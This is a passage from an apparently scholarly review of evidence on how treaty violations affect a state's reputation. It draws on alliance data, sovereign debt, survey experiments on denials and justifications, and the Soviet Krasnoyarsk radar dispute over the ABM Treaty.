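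In the same models, with the score and the fading effect both included, major-power status multiplied the odds of a new alliance by about four. The Soviet Union's score of 59 would cut those odds by roughly 45%. Major-power status would more than offset that penalty, leaving a great power with the Soviet record about twice the odds of an otherwise similar minor power with no violations. These figures are rough because LeVeck and Narang round their coefficients to two decimal places, but rounding could not reverse the comparison. The published models apply the same proportional penalty to every state, so they can't show whether partners forgive great powers more readily.

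The same appendix is relevant to Brewster's question of whether a reputation belongs to the state or to its current government. When LeVeck and Narang assigned the score to the leader instead of the state, it still predicted fewer new alliances, so the results don't settle the question. LeVeck and Narang prefer to assign it to the state, because alliances usually outlast the leaders who sign them and many leaders leave office before they have much of a record.

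### Stricter terms and larger alliances

Even if most violators find allies again, they may get worse terms. Mattes (2012) studied this in bilateral alliances formed between 1919 and 2001 in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*. She expected states to write a more careful treaty if a prospective member had broken an alliance before, by specifying more precisely when the duty to help applies, tying the alliance to cooperation on other subjects, or setting up joint military institutions. These measures are burdensome, so partners would want them only if they had reason to worry.

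Mattes expected the effect mainly in alliances between states of similar power. When a major power allies with a minor one, the major power can do without the safeguards because it depends less on its ally's help, and the minor power wants them but can't insist. Her results generally supported these predictions. If they hold for arms control, Borland could make Arland accept more inspectors after the launcher scandal because the two are equally powerful, whereas Corland might have to sign Arland's pipeline contract as it stood. The reputational cost to a great power would then depend on its partners' bargaining power.

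The link between reliability and treaty design may be less regular than this implies. Leppo's *Abandonment and Entrapment Within Military Alliances* found that the degree of institutionalisation in bilateral defence alliances after the Second World War did not vary linearly with state reliability. An ally has to worry that its partner will drag it into a war as well as that its partner will stay out of one, and close military integration may make the first danger worse.

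Narang and LeVeck studied how a partner's reliability affects the kind of alliance states choose. They compared a state's alliances to an investor's portfolio. A state under attack has no help if its only ally fails to fight, but in a ten-state alliance it would still have eight others. States should therefore prefer to ally with an unreliable partner as part of a large group. In 602 cases of a state gaining a new alliance, each past violation made the alliance about 4% more likely to be multilateral. The effect is statistically significant but small, and adding the violation record to the model explained about one more percentage point of the variation.

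Narang and LeVeck controlled for major-power status in this test, and the effect of that status was not statistically significant. They also included only states that had gained an alliance, which leaves out violators that nobody would accept as an ally. Their example is NATO's admission of eastern European states after western ones. It fits the test poorly, because the worry was more about how the eastern states might behave in future than about any alliances they had broken.

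Narang and LeVeck also found that the less reliable members of an alliance tended to be militarily stronger. They see this strength as compensation for their unreliability, much as a risky bond pays higher interest. The same pattern would appear if strong states broke more alliances and their partners had to put up with it, which is roughly what Leeds's findings suggest.

In their last test, Narang and LeVeck examined the violator's partners. A state had about 5% more bilateral alliances for each additional violation by its least reliable ally. They advise caution, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one among them. If the result is right, a violator's allies stay with it but depend on it less, and they bear part of the burden of its bad reputation because they have to negotiate and maintain additional alliances as insurance.

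### Leaving a treaty openly

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) examines what happens to international cooperation when a state withdraws from a treaty. Withdrawal is usually lawful, so it is a weaker test of a reputation for compliance than cheating is. But withdrawals are easier to study, because the United Nations publishes treaty records and every government can learn of a withdrawal at about the same time.

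From 1945 to 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties a total of 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one departure makes others more likely. He measured the change after each exit in how often the remaining members ratified agreements with the departing state, and compared it with the change among states that had never joined the treaty. If the departing state had merely lost interest in treaties, both groups should have ratified fewer agreements with it.

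Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while non-members did not react similarly. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more attention. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced ratification of agreements on other subjects, but leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did not. Schmidt says that his finding applies to weak and strong states alike, which makes it one of the few results here that explicitly include powerful states.

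Schmidt doubts that reputation explains why a treaty's members pulled back from a state that left it. Non-members had the same information, so they should have pulled back too if the exit had shown the state to be unreliable. Crescenzi and colleagues had argued that states also learn from how a country treats others like themselves, but Schmidt argues that direct experience counts for more, because the members feel let down and bear the material costs. When France left the agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, the other members had known it was coming but still reacted angrily and tried to punish it, which is closer to retaliation than to a changed belief about French promises.

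However, non-members may have learned little from a lawful exit. As Schmidt acknowledges, a state that gives notice and leaves might even seem to respect the rules, since it could have stayed and cheated. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Australian prime minister regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it. Outsiders would learn something new if secret cheating were exposed. Schmidt's result is therefore a reason to doubt that Corland would react as strongly as Borland, but it doesn't establish that Corland would ignore the photographs.

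### Debts and currency rules

Government debt offers a longer record, and interest rates provide a direct measure of trust. Tomz studied three centuries of this debt in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). In his theory, a default in a slump does limited damage to a government's reputation because many governments would default then, while a default in prosperity suggests that the government is a bad risk. A government that keeps paying through a slump improves its reputation. Tomz found that lending broadly followed this pattern, and that new borrowers paid higher interest until they built a record. LeVeck and Narang's result on hard times is very similar, though it comes from a different field.

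Tomz also checked whether states repaid because they feared retaliation. He found little evidence that creditor governments generally used gunboats or trade sanctions to collect debts, which makes fear of losing lenders' trust the more plausible reason. Lenders can detect and punish a broken commitment more easily than foreign ministries can, though, because a missed payment is rarely in doubt and lenders can charge a risky borrower more. Defaulters were mostly weaker states, but Soviet Russia, which repudiated the tsarist debt in 1918, was a large exception.

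Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. Members could postpone this obligation, so researchers can study compliance by comparing governments that accepted it with governments that had not. Beth Simmons compared the two groups in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). She found that governments that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose restrictions, and that they complied more when other countries in their region did. Since the Fund put little overt pressure on them, she attributed their compliance to concern for their reputation in competitive markets.

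Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the comparison might only reflect which kinds of governments sign. Suppose 50 of 100 countries have sound finances, and 45 of those will keep payments free of restrictions whether they sign or not. Of the 50 with shaky finances, only 20 will. If all the sound countries sign and none of the shaky ones do, 90% of signatories and 40% of the rest will comply, even though signing has changed no country's behaviour. Controlling for reserves or growth helps only if the researcher can measure everything that makes a government likely to sign.

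Von Stein built a model that allowed for unmeasured causes of both signing and complying, and found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by matching signatories to similar countries that hadn't signed, and still found that the commitment had an effect. The exchange didn't settle the size of that effect, because matching can't remove unmeasured differences and von Stein's approach depends on assumptions about how the unmeasured causes work.

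The selection problem matters for arms control because governments mostly sign limits they already expect to be able to live with, so good compliance is weak evidence that fear for their reputation restrained them. Compliance records can also understate the effect of reputation. A government may refuse to sign a treaty because it expects to be tempted to violate it and doesn't want to be caught, and the records won't show that reputation influenced this decision.

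### Reputation for resolve

Much of the quantitative literature on reputation concerns resolve. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) disputed the claim by Mercer and others that reputations for resolve don't form. They argued that it is misleading to contrast reputation with power and interests, because observers partly infer a state's interests from its past actions. They found that a state's behavior in past disputes was closely connected to whether others started new ones with it.

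In an article for *War on the Rocks*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo listed research on alliances and sovereign debt as further evidence that governments judge credibility by past behaviour. This is reasonable evidence that leaders consider the past at all. But a finding about resolve may not predict what happens after a treaty violation, because the same act can hurt a state's reputation for keeping promises and strengthen its reputation for resolve. When Arland builds its 20 extra launchers and refuses to give them up, Borland may decide that Arland's promises are worthless and also that its threats are serious. A government that mainly wants others to fear it might accept that outcome.

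Reputations for resolve and for compliance also matter to different audiences. A reputation for resolve is useful if it deters potential attackers, so researchers look for disputes that other states start. Evidence about compliance has to come from agreements and their terms, because the audience is potential partners deciding whether to sign. In either case, belief may not be enough to change behaviour. A critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, also writing in *War on the Rocks*, questioned whether their tests measured resolve at all, and pointed out that Saddam Hussein had believed an American threat and resisted anyway. Similarly, a government may distrust a great power's signature and still want the treaty.

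### Few great powers and few secrets

The alliance studies contain hundreds or thousands of observations but very few violations by great powers. Readers can count these violations using LeVeck and Narang's appendix.

| State | Years of the violations | Unreliability score after the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1938, 1939, 1940, 1941, 1945 | 59 |
| France | 1935, 1938, 1939, 1966 | 113 |
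| Germany | 1933, 1938, 1940, 1941 | 86 |
| Italy | 1936, 1939, 1941, 1943 | 66 |
| Britain | 1975 | 68 |
| United States | 1980 | 11 |

Of the 19 violations in the table, 16 took place between 1933 and 1945, when Europe was heading for war or at war. The other three date from the nuclear age, too few for any statistical estimate. What happened to the alliances of Germany and Italy afterwards owed far more to defeat and new governments than to the pacts they had broken. China doesn't appear in the list. A clean record may also mean little, since Narang and LeVeck concede that their count doesn't distinguish states that kept their promises from states that were never called on to keep them.

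Most of the violations were also public by their nature. The American entry for 1980 probably refers to the defence treaty with Taiwan, which President Carter ended by giving the required year's notice. When a state declares an alliance over or stays out of a war, nobody has to prove what it did, and it has little to gain from a denial. The facts about a secret missile programme are easier to doubt, but a state caught running one in violation of a treaty may look dishonest as well as unreliable. The alliance data can't show whether the doubt reduces the reputational damage more than the dishonesty adds to it.

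A state that distrusts its partner also has different options in an alliance than under an arms control treaty. If it doubts an ally, it can find others, or put that ally in a larger group where its failure would matter less. Borland cannot do the same about Arland's launchers, because more signatories would not reduce the threat from the 20 missiles that Arland had hidden. Borland has to obtain better inspection, build more weapons of its own, or accept the risk.

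## Survey experiments on broken agreements

Alliance records don't show what a violator's partners would have done if it had kept its word. A survey experiment can show this on a small scale, because the researcher can vary whether the country kept its word. A pollster in Corland might recruit 1,000 people and tell a random half that Arland kept to its limit of 100 launchers, and the other half that it built 120, with the rest of the story identical. Random selection gives both halves about the same mix of hawks, doves and people unfamiliar with Arland, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the breach. If 60% of those told that Arland complied expect it to keep its next agreement, compared with 40% of those told that it didn't, the breach has reduced trust in Arland by 20 percentage points.

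Survey experiments randomly assign who reads about a breach, so they also avoid a problem with the alliance data, which includes violators whose need for allies has changed. However, respondents react to an invented story, and their answers have no consequences for them.

### Carry-over from one field to another

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (Kim 2019) reports surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. The Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. They then read that an independent monitoring organisation had reported either that South Korea had kept the treaty or that it had violated it in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Finally, they read that the two governments were considering an agreement to protect historical monuments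 in wartime, and Kim asked them how likely South Korea was to comply with it.

The breach lowered expected compliance by 23.3 percentage points, or about 1.4 steps on the seven-point response scale. This is a large effect for a single violation by a friendly country. However, the other group had just read a monitor's report that South Korea had complied with the treaty, which presumably raised their trust. The difference therefore combines what a state loses by breaking a treaty with what it gains when a monitor confirms that it complied.

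To study carry-over, Kim told every respondent about the violation and varied the subject of the new agreement. Americans' expectations of compliance were 4.7 points higher for an agreement on monuments than for another agreement on prisoners, and 10 points higher still for one on tariffs. Kim concluded that the damage is smaller when the new agreement's subject is less related to the original breach.

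The effect on trust in trade agreements is harder to measure, because no group read about a compliant South Korea and a tariff agreement. If Americans would have trusted a compliant South Korea equally on all three subjects, the breach lowered their trust by about 28 points on prisoners, 23 on monuments and 13 on tariffs. The drop on tariffs, which had nothing to do with war, would then be nearly half the drop on prisoners. But respondents may simply think that countries are more likely to keep trade agreements. To check for this, Kim asked them to explain their answers, and they more often described the subjects as separate than called one agreement easier to keep.

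These figures look more like Guzman's ripples than the separate reputations of Downs and Jones. The pressure to mistreat captured spies has little to do with tariffs, so Downs and Jones would expect almost no loss of trust on tariffs. But ordinary citizens have less reason than governments to study a treaty partner closely, so they probably use cruder rules than Downs and Jones's model requires.

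The South Koreans read the same story about their own government, and Kim asked them what they thought Americans would believe. They expected the breach to lower American trust by 12.6 points. They expected Americans to trust South Korea 5.9 points more on monuments than on prisoners, but no more on tariffs than on monuments. One respondent wrote that South Korea had already lost American trust and that a new treaty would change nothing. Kim warns against comparing the size of the drops in the two countries, since the translation alone could have affected them. But the patterns across issues differ, and South Koreans seem to have expected the damage to spread further than it did.

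This matters for deterrence because a government deciding whether to cheat can only consider the consequences it expects. Kim sees a similar exaggeration in American warnings from 2002, when President Bush withdrew the US signature from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The lawyer David Scheffer suggested that other governments might respond by abandoning agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Kim found no significant legal repercussions of that kind in other fields.

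However, South Korea depends on the United States for protection against an existential threat, and Kim acknowledges that this may have made its citizens unusually anxious about American opinion. Citizens of a great power might worry much less. The study tests only violations by South Korea, the weaker ally, because Kim expected respondents to reject a story in which the United States tortured North Korean operatives.

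### Rivals and allies

Other researchers have made China the violator. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine a confrontation in which China makes a demand of the United States. Such a demand combines a threat with an assurance that China will stop there if the United States complies. If the assurance isn't credible, the United States has little reason to give in. Cebul and colleagues varied China's relative power and its record of restraint, and asked respondents whether China would still contest the American military presence after the United States had accepted the demand.

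In the regression tables published with Cebul and colleagues' article, a record of restraint made the assurance 0.29 to 0.35 points more credible on a five-point scale, depending on the statistical model, while greater Chinese power made it 0.18 to 0.28 points less credible. A powerful state's promise to stop therefore seems less credible from the start, and the state may need a good record to make up the difference. This suggests that great powers need a reputation for keeping such promises more than other states do, even if they are better able to survive without one. The effect of China's record did not depend significantly on how powerful China was, so these results give no sign that power protects a state from the effects of a bad record.

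In this scenario, though, a China with a bad record had also behaved more aggressively in the past. Respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken promise, a problem Blandford's theory shares. A later experiment, fielded in May 2024 on 1,515 American adults, was designed to separate the two. The researcher preregistered it, filing the hypotheses and main measures before collecting the data so that nobody could choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

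Respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of each group also learned that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, which was China's promise of a peaceful rise or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. All respondents then said how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

News of the broken commitment lowered China's credibility by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents likely to believe future commitments fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan just missed statistical significance. The difference between the two countries was significant on both measures. The broken promise therefore damaged China's credibility beyond any damage the weapons had already done, although both promises were broad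 declarations of policy rather than treaties with numbers to check.

This result fits Mercer's prediction that observers excuse an ally and blame a rival's character. It fits Guzman's thresholds less well. Americans probably expected less of China, so its breach should have surprised them less and done less harm to its reputation. But Americans also had reason to welcome a stronger Japan and fear a stronger China, so the result can't show whether friendship or self-interest made them lenient toward Japan. To find out, a researcher would have to describe an ally whose breach harms the United States.

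The researcher used four other measures for each country: support for the change of policy, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government and trust in its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not lose significantly more than Japan on any of these measures. Respondents found China's promises less believable after reading about the breach, but they were not significantly less willing to work with its government. Lost trust leads to a reputational cost only if somebody acts on it, and these answers suggest that many people would not.

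Because the studies use different scales, each effect is given here as a share of the full length of its scale. The loss was about 23% for South Korea in Kim's study, 13% for China and 5% for Japan in the 2024 experiment, and between 7% and 9% for China in Cebul and colleagues' study. These figures don't show that Americans judge South Korea most harshly, because the studies also differed in design. Kim's respondents read about a formal treaty with the United States and a monitor's finding that South Korea had broken it, and he compared them with people who had read that it complied. In the 2024 experiment, the comparison group read nothing about promises.

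### Answering an accusation

In the experiments described so far, the accused state does not respond, though real governments usually do. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, compared two governments that had handed asylum seekers to countries that then tortured them. Sweden largely accepted a United Nations committee's finding but blamed Egypt for misleading it. Kyrgyzstan argued that its obligations to a regional security organisation had required the extraditions. Morse and Pratt believe such replies can change how much a breach damages a state's reputation, because audiences first decide whether the state was responsible and then whether it is likely to do the same again.

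*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) tested how foreign audiences react to a government's replies to accusations, using a survey of about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Each respondent read about an unnamed country whose troops may have invaded a neighbour, and about one accused of imprisoning members of opposition groups. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies. In the invasion story, it could deny involvement and blame separatists, justify the attack as self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists, or dismiss the rules on the use of force as obsolete. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

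The main outcome was willingness to punish, measured by an index of support for public condemnation, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties and material help for the victims. The table compares each reply with a refusal to comment.

| Reply | Change in Americans' willingness to punish | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.16, about a fifth of a standard deviation | No remaining effect |
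| Justification | −0.28, about a third of a standard deviation | About −0.18 |
| Attack on the rule | Small and not significant | Small and not significant |

The denial made respondents 0.3 points less certain, on a five-point scale, that the government was guilty, but didn't make the act seem less bad. The justification made the act seem less bad and had no significant effect on certainty. This may explain why the UN could cancel the denial's effect with physical evidence and eyewitness testimony, but could only weaken the justification's effect by rejecting it. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on questions of right and wrong, or that people in general change their minds more easily about facts.

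Morse and Pratt also varied whether the accused country had a history of obeying international law or of breaking it. The justification had an effect about 50% larger than that of this history, and the denial had an effect only slightly smaller than that of the history. So a short statement from the accused government could offset most or all of the extra hostility that a bad record attracted. However, the country had no name, and respondents knew nothing else about it. Kim used a real country partly because he thought an invented one would exaggerate the effect of any new information.

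The results for denials give less reason to hope that exposure will deter cheating. An unanswered denial reduced support for punishment, and when the UN rebutted the denial, support was about the same as if the government had stayed silent. Respondents didn't appear to penalize the lie itself, so a government reasoning from these results would have as little to lose by lying as Iklé's violator had by cheating. But respondents read the rebuttal immediately after the denial, and the survey measured their support for punishment, not their trust in the government's next promise. A lie might do more damage to that trust, particularly if the government repeats it for years.

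Attacking the accuser did not appear to work well either in this experiment. The reply closest to such an attack was an attack on the rule. Morse and Pratt also told some respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias, as a violator might say about its inspectors. This didn't significantly weaken the UN's rebuttals, although the survey was too small to detect a modest effect. The experiment also didn't test accusations from a rival's intelligence service, which would probably be easier to discredit than the UN.

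### Officials and foreign ministries

Diplomats and defence officials have more influence than voters over how a state responds to a breach, but few experiments include them. In November and December 2024, Morse and Pratt used LinkedIn to message about 22,000 people whose profiles listed jobs in foreign or defence ministries. About 2% took part, and 285 officials remained after exclusions. They worked for 37 governments, but 56% were American. Most held mid-level posts, and roughly a third had more senior or specialised ones.

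The officials reacted much as the American public had. Justifications clearly lowered their willingness to punish, denials probably did, and attacks on the rule made no difference. A UN rebuttal again cancelled the effect of denials but not of justifications. This partly answers the complaint that we can't learn about governments from surveys of ordinary citizens, although officials who reply to a stranger's message on LinkedIn may not be typical.

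Officials from richer Western countries and officials from the Global South seemed to respond to different replies. Among the Western officials, a justification lowered willingness to punish by 0.64, or three quarters of a standard deviation, while denials had little effect. Among officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria, denials lowered it but justifications didn't, and their support for punishment was predicted by certainty about guilt, not by outrage. If this is right, a great power that wants to keep its partners in the Global South should dispute the evidence, and one that wants to calm Western governments should admit the act and explain it, though it would be hard to do both convincingly.

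The evidence for this difference is weak. Morse and Pratt split 285 officials among seven versions of each story, which left only about 40 per version, and fewer once they divided the officials by region. The differences between regions were not statistically significant. Morse and Pratt call the finding suggestive, and it is better treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger survey.

### Replies that please voters at home

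A government may not prefer the reply that works best abroad, because its own citizens are listening too. In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked 2,529 Americans in May 2020 to imagine that a future US government had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons story, an expert body found that the government had breached the treaty by failing to destroy a stockpile. Depending on the version, the government then said nothing, apologised, promised to do better, blamed and fired a low-level bureaucrat, appealed to the national interest, or denied the body's authority to judge the United States.

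When the government did not reply, more than 60% of respondents thought it likely to break international law again. An apology or a renewed promise reduced this to 45%, and blaming the bureaucrat reduced it by less. The two defiant replies made future compliance seem less likely, but they raised the belief that the government looks out for its citizens by about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale. The appeal to the national interest raised this belief more than the attack on the expert body's authority did. Every kind of reply increased support for the government at the next election.

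A government can therefore gain votes by behaving in a way that makes its promises less credible. This fits Phelan's view of reputation as a public good. The temptation should be greatest for leaders with hawkish supporters, because Morse and Pratt found that hawks gave a government less credit for honesty and for seeming likely to obey the law. Morse and Pratt also found little difference between the three treaties, which is useful because most experiments on international law don't involve weapons.

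The respondents were judging their own government, so their answers don't measure its reputation among other states. Foreigners would plausibly also see an apology as a better sign than defiance, but they might suspect a trick, especially from a rival. None of the foreign audiences in the 2025 experiment read an apology. The government did best at home when a later review found that it had complied after all, so its replies reduced the political damage from the violation without removing it.

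### From stated beliefs to decisions

UC Santa Barbara's *How information disorder shapes global politics* quotes Julia Morse as saying that legality may not matter in the end, and that "it matters who wins the contest over public perceptions of behavior." Her experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Rhetoric changed how people reacted to an accusation, but evidence from a trusted body outweighed denials, and a finding of compliance helped the accused more than any excuse did.

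In their 2019 paper, Morse and Pratt list what must happen before a breach has consequences for a state. Somebody must detect the breach and tell those who can respond, who must then hold the state responsible, lower their expectations of its future conduct, and treat it differently. In most of these experiments, the researcher handles detection and publicity by telling respondents about the breach, usually in a couple of sentences. Kim's respondents were given a monitor's finding, and in the 2024 experiment the government announced its own build-up, so respondents had no reason to doubt that the weapons existed. Only the accusations in the 2025 experiment left room for doubt, and a single denial reduced support for punishment.

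Survey experiments measure the change in expectations well, but they probably overstate it for governments. A respondent who knows little about China and reads one paragraph about a broken promise has little other information to judge by. Downs and Jones argued that states usually have plenty of information about a partner's past, so a single breach changes their expectations less. Respondents also answer within minutes of reading the news, and a one-time survey can't show whether the effect lasts a week or about 15 years, as it does with broken alliances.

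Morse and Pratt limit their theory to accusations that attract public attention, such as those of invasion or prisoner abuse. A breach of a technical limit on weapons may never attract that attention. Outrage would then matter less and officials' certainty about the facts would matter more, so denials should be more useful to the violator and independent evidence more useful to everyone else.

These experiments provide the least evidence on whether governments then treat the violator differently. Survey respondents can favour sanctions without losing an export market. Governments also consider what others will do. Morse and Pratt point out that a permanent member of the Security Council may prefer not to veto a punishment if it would be the only one objecting. Similarly, Corland's ministers might distrust Arland and still sign the pipeline contract if they expected their neighbours to sign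 similar ones.

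## Soviet violations that Moscow later admitted

Governments sometimes sign agreements with partners they distrust. In early December 1987, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of still violating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviet Union had also moved two more radars to a site where the treaty forbade them. Within days, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of both countries' missiles.

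Moscow eventually admitted to two treaty violations, a giant radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk and a secret biological weapons programme. The weapons programme was a far larger breach and stayed hidden for longer. Some internal Soviet papers are now public, so historians can compare what Soviet officials knew with what they told other governments, and what those governments knew with what they did about it.

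### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be readier to strike first. The negotiators tightly limited the large radars that track incoming warheads, since these take longer to build than any other part of such a defence. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 paper by Nitze and Timbie for Secretary of State George Shultz, quotes the rule that each side could build early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the edge of a country can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the land behind it, while a radar in the interior could do both. If one side began building a radar in its interior, the other would have years of notice that a forbidden defence might follow.

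In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a ten-storey radar that had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar's location and direction both violated the treaty, because it stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, as the newspaper reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*.

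Moscow seems to have chosen the site of the Krasnoyarsk radar mainly to save money. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, gives this account in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet negotiators. The Soviet Union had a gap in its warning network to the northeast. A lawful site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure, while Krasnoyarsk was much easier to build on. The defence minister and the General Staff settled the argument in favour of the cheaper site, with a cover story that the radar would track objects in space. The two negotiators recalled that nobody had imagined such serious political trouble. If so, the prospect of reputational damage could not have deterred the decision-makers, because they expected hardly any. But they must have expected questions, since they prepared a cover story.

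An early-warning radar in that position violated the treaty whatever else it could do, so the Americans did not have to prove what it was for. Robert Gates of the CIA acknowledged that analysts disagreed about how well it would suit a missile defence, according to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. Attribution was also easy, since only a government could have built the radar.

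Soviet officials claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's explanations. The National Security Archive in Washington has published the note in translation. The Soviet government kept giving the same explanations for nearly three years after Katayev wrote it.

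### What Washington withheld

At first, exposure changed very little. Moscow kept building, and four years after the satellite found the radar, it signed the INF Treaty without having corrected the violation. Reagan's report that month had warned that there could be no "confidence in agreements" if a country chose which provisions to obey. The signing of the INF Treaty alone would suggest that he didn't mean it.

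However, the United States treated the next agreement, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), differently. It would cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev wanted it badly. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers met to decide whether to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the heads of the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency were in favour, while the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were against. The opponents argued that if the treaty collapsed, the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly, while the United States had no banned project that it wanted to start.

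Before the meeting, Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, had sent him a paper titled *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the ABM Treaty. Opponents of declaring the radar a material breach warned that doing so without taking action would look weak to Moscow. Supporters replied that if the administration couldn't act on so clear a violation, later governments could not hope to act on less clear ones. Twenty senators had written that American credibility would suffer if Reagan softened his position. So five years after the radar's discovery, officials in Washington were worrying about their own reputation for resolve as well as Moscow's reputation for compliance. The one firm measure in both of Powell's options was to refuse START, and a parallel agreement on space defences, until Moscow resolved the violation.

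The two countries reviewed the ABM Treaty in Geneva that August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, told his American counterpart, William Burns, over lunch that Moscow recognised that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested narrowing its beam with baffles, subject to American inspection, and then hinted that Moscow might have to destroy it. He asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. By the following week he had no authority to offer destruction and said a Kremlin faction strongly opposed it. Burns would accept only demolition, and the review ended without a joint statement. The U.S. government's *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that the radar's existence made it impossible to conclude START.

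Three weeks later Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told Shultz that the radar could become an international centre for space research. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he claimed that any audience would find the American objection indefensible. Shultz answered that the two countries had restricted these radars to gain time. An inland radar that tracked satellites this year could go back to tracking warheads the next, so the radar's existence was the problem. Nitze and Timbie then said that both antennas and the two buildings that held them had to be removed, but Moscow could keep the power supply.

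Readers can trace Moscow's terms from an internal leadership paper, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, through the talks to the final concession.

| Date | What Moscow was ready to offer | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | A pause in construction of more than a year | A similar pause at an American radar site in England, and talks on American radars |
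| November 1987, as a last resort | Dismantling the radar's equipment | A promise by both sides not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years |
| August 1988 | Altering the radar, or possibly destroying it | A joint statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty |
| September 1988 | Turning it into an international space centre | No matching change to American radars |
| September 1989 | Dismantling it completely | No stated condition |

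The American position hardly changed during this period. The briefing book for President-elect Bush, quoted in another State Department *Editorial Note*, repeated that there would be no further strategic arms agreement while the violation remained unresolved. Reagan never retaliated, and two days before he left office he wrote in his diary that there was no time to upgrade the violation to a material breach.

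### Reputation or bargaining

The demand for demolition looks mostly like linkage. Washington named the buildings that Moscow had to remove and said what it would withhold until they were gone. Tearing down a radar restores the years of warning that Shultz was arguing about, though it does not make a government more honest. Soviet officials also saw the demand as a bargain, since they spent two years looking for something in exchange.

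Downs and Jones's test, based on where the injured state cuts back cooperation, is less decisive here. START was the agreement Moscow most wanted, so withholding it was a good way to apply pressure. It was also where Soviet cheating could hurt the United States most, so distrust would have been a reason to withhold it too. The INF Treaty helps to separate these two motives, because a government convinced that Moscow would break any important arms agreement should have hesitated over that treaty as well.

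Lost trust still mattered, partly because it made the linkage between the radar and START believable. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one. Twenty had signed the letter about the radar, which reminded Reagan that in 1987 the Senate had voted overwhelmingly, and the House unanimously, that it was a clear violation. They didn't threaten to vote against START, but Soviet diplomats could see that they were more than half the number needed to block it. Iklé had doubted that a democracy would keep up its response to a breach, but this response lasted through a change of president, probably because the Americans only had to decline to sign.

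The pressure also worked because Moscow valued the ABM Treaty as a brake on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for missile defences in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* connected the Soviet decision to let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar in September 1987 with the hope that the treaty would restrain the programme. The radar gave Americans who disliked the treaty a respectable argument for leaving it, so Iklé's objection to restorative measures had less force here.

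The harm the linkage did to Moscow is harder to estimate. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991, almost two years after the Soviet concession on the radar, so other disputes must also have delayed it. Gorbachev also had many other reasons to want better relations with the West, and a different Soviet leader might have kept the radar and gone without the treaty.

### What the admission cost Moscow

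Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker in September 1989 that Moscow would dismantle the radar. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the military had misled the country's political leaders, who had needed four years to learn the whole truth. Katayev's note makes this hard to accept in full, since a Central Committee official had clearly described the violation in 1986. Shevardnadze himself had signed the leadership paper that treated the radar as something to trade.

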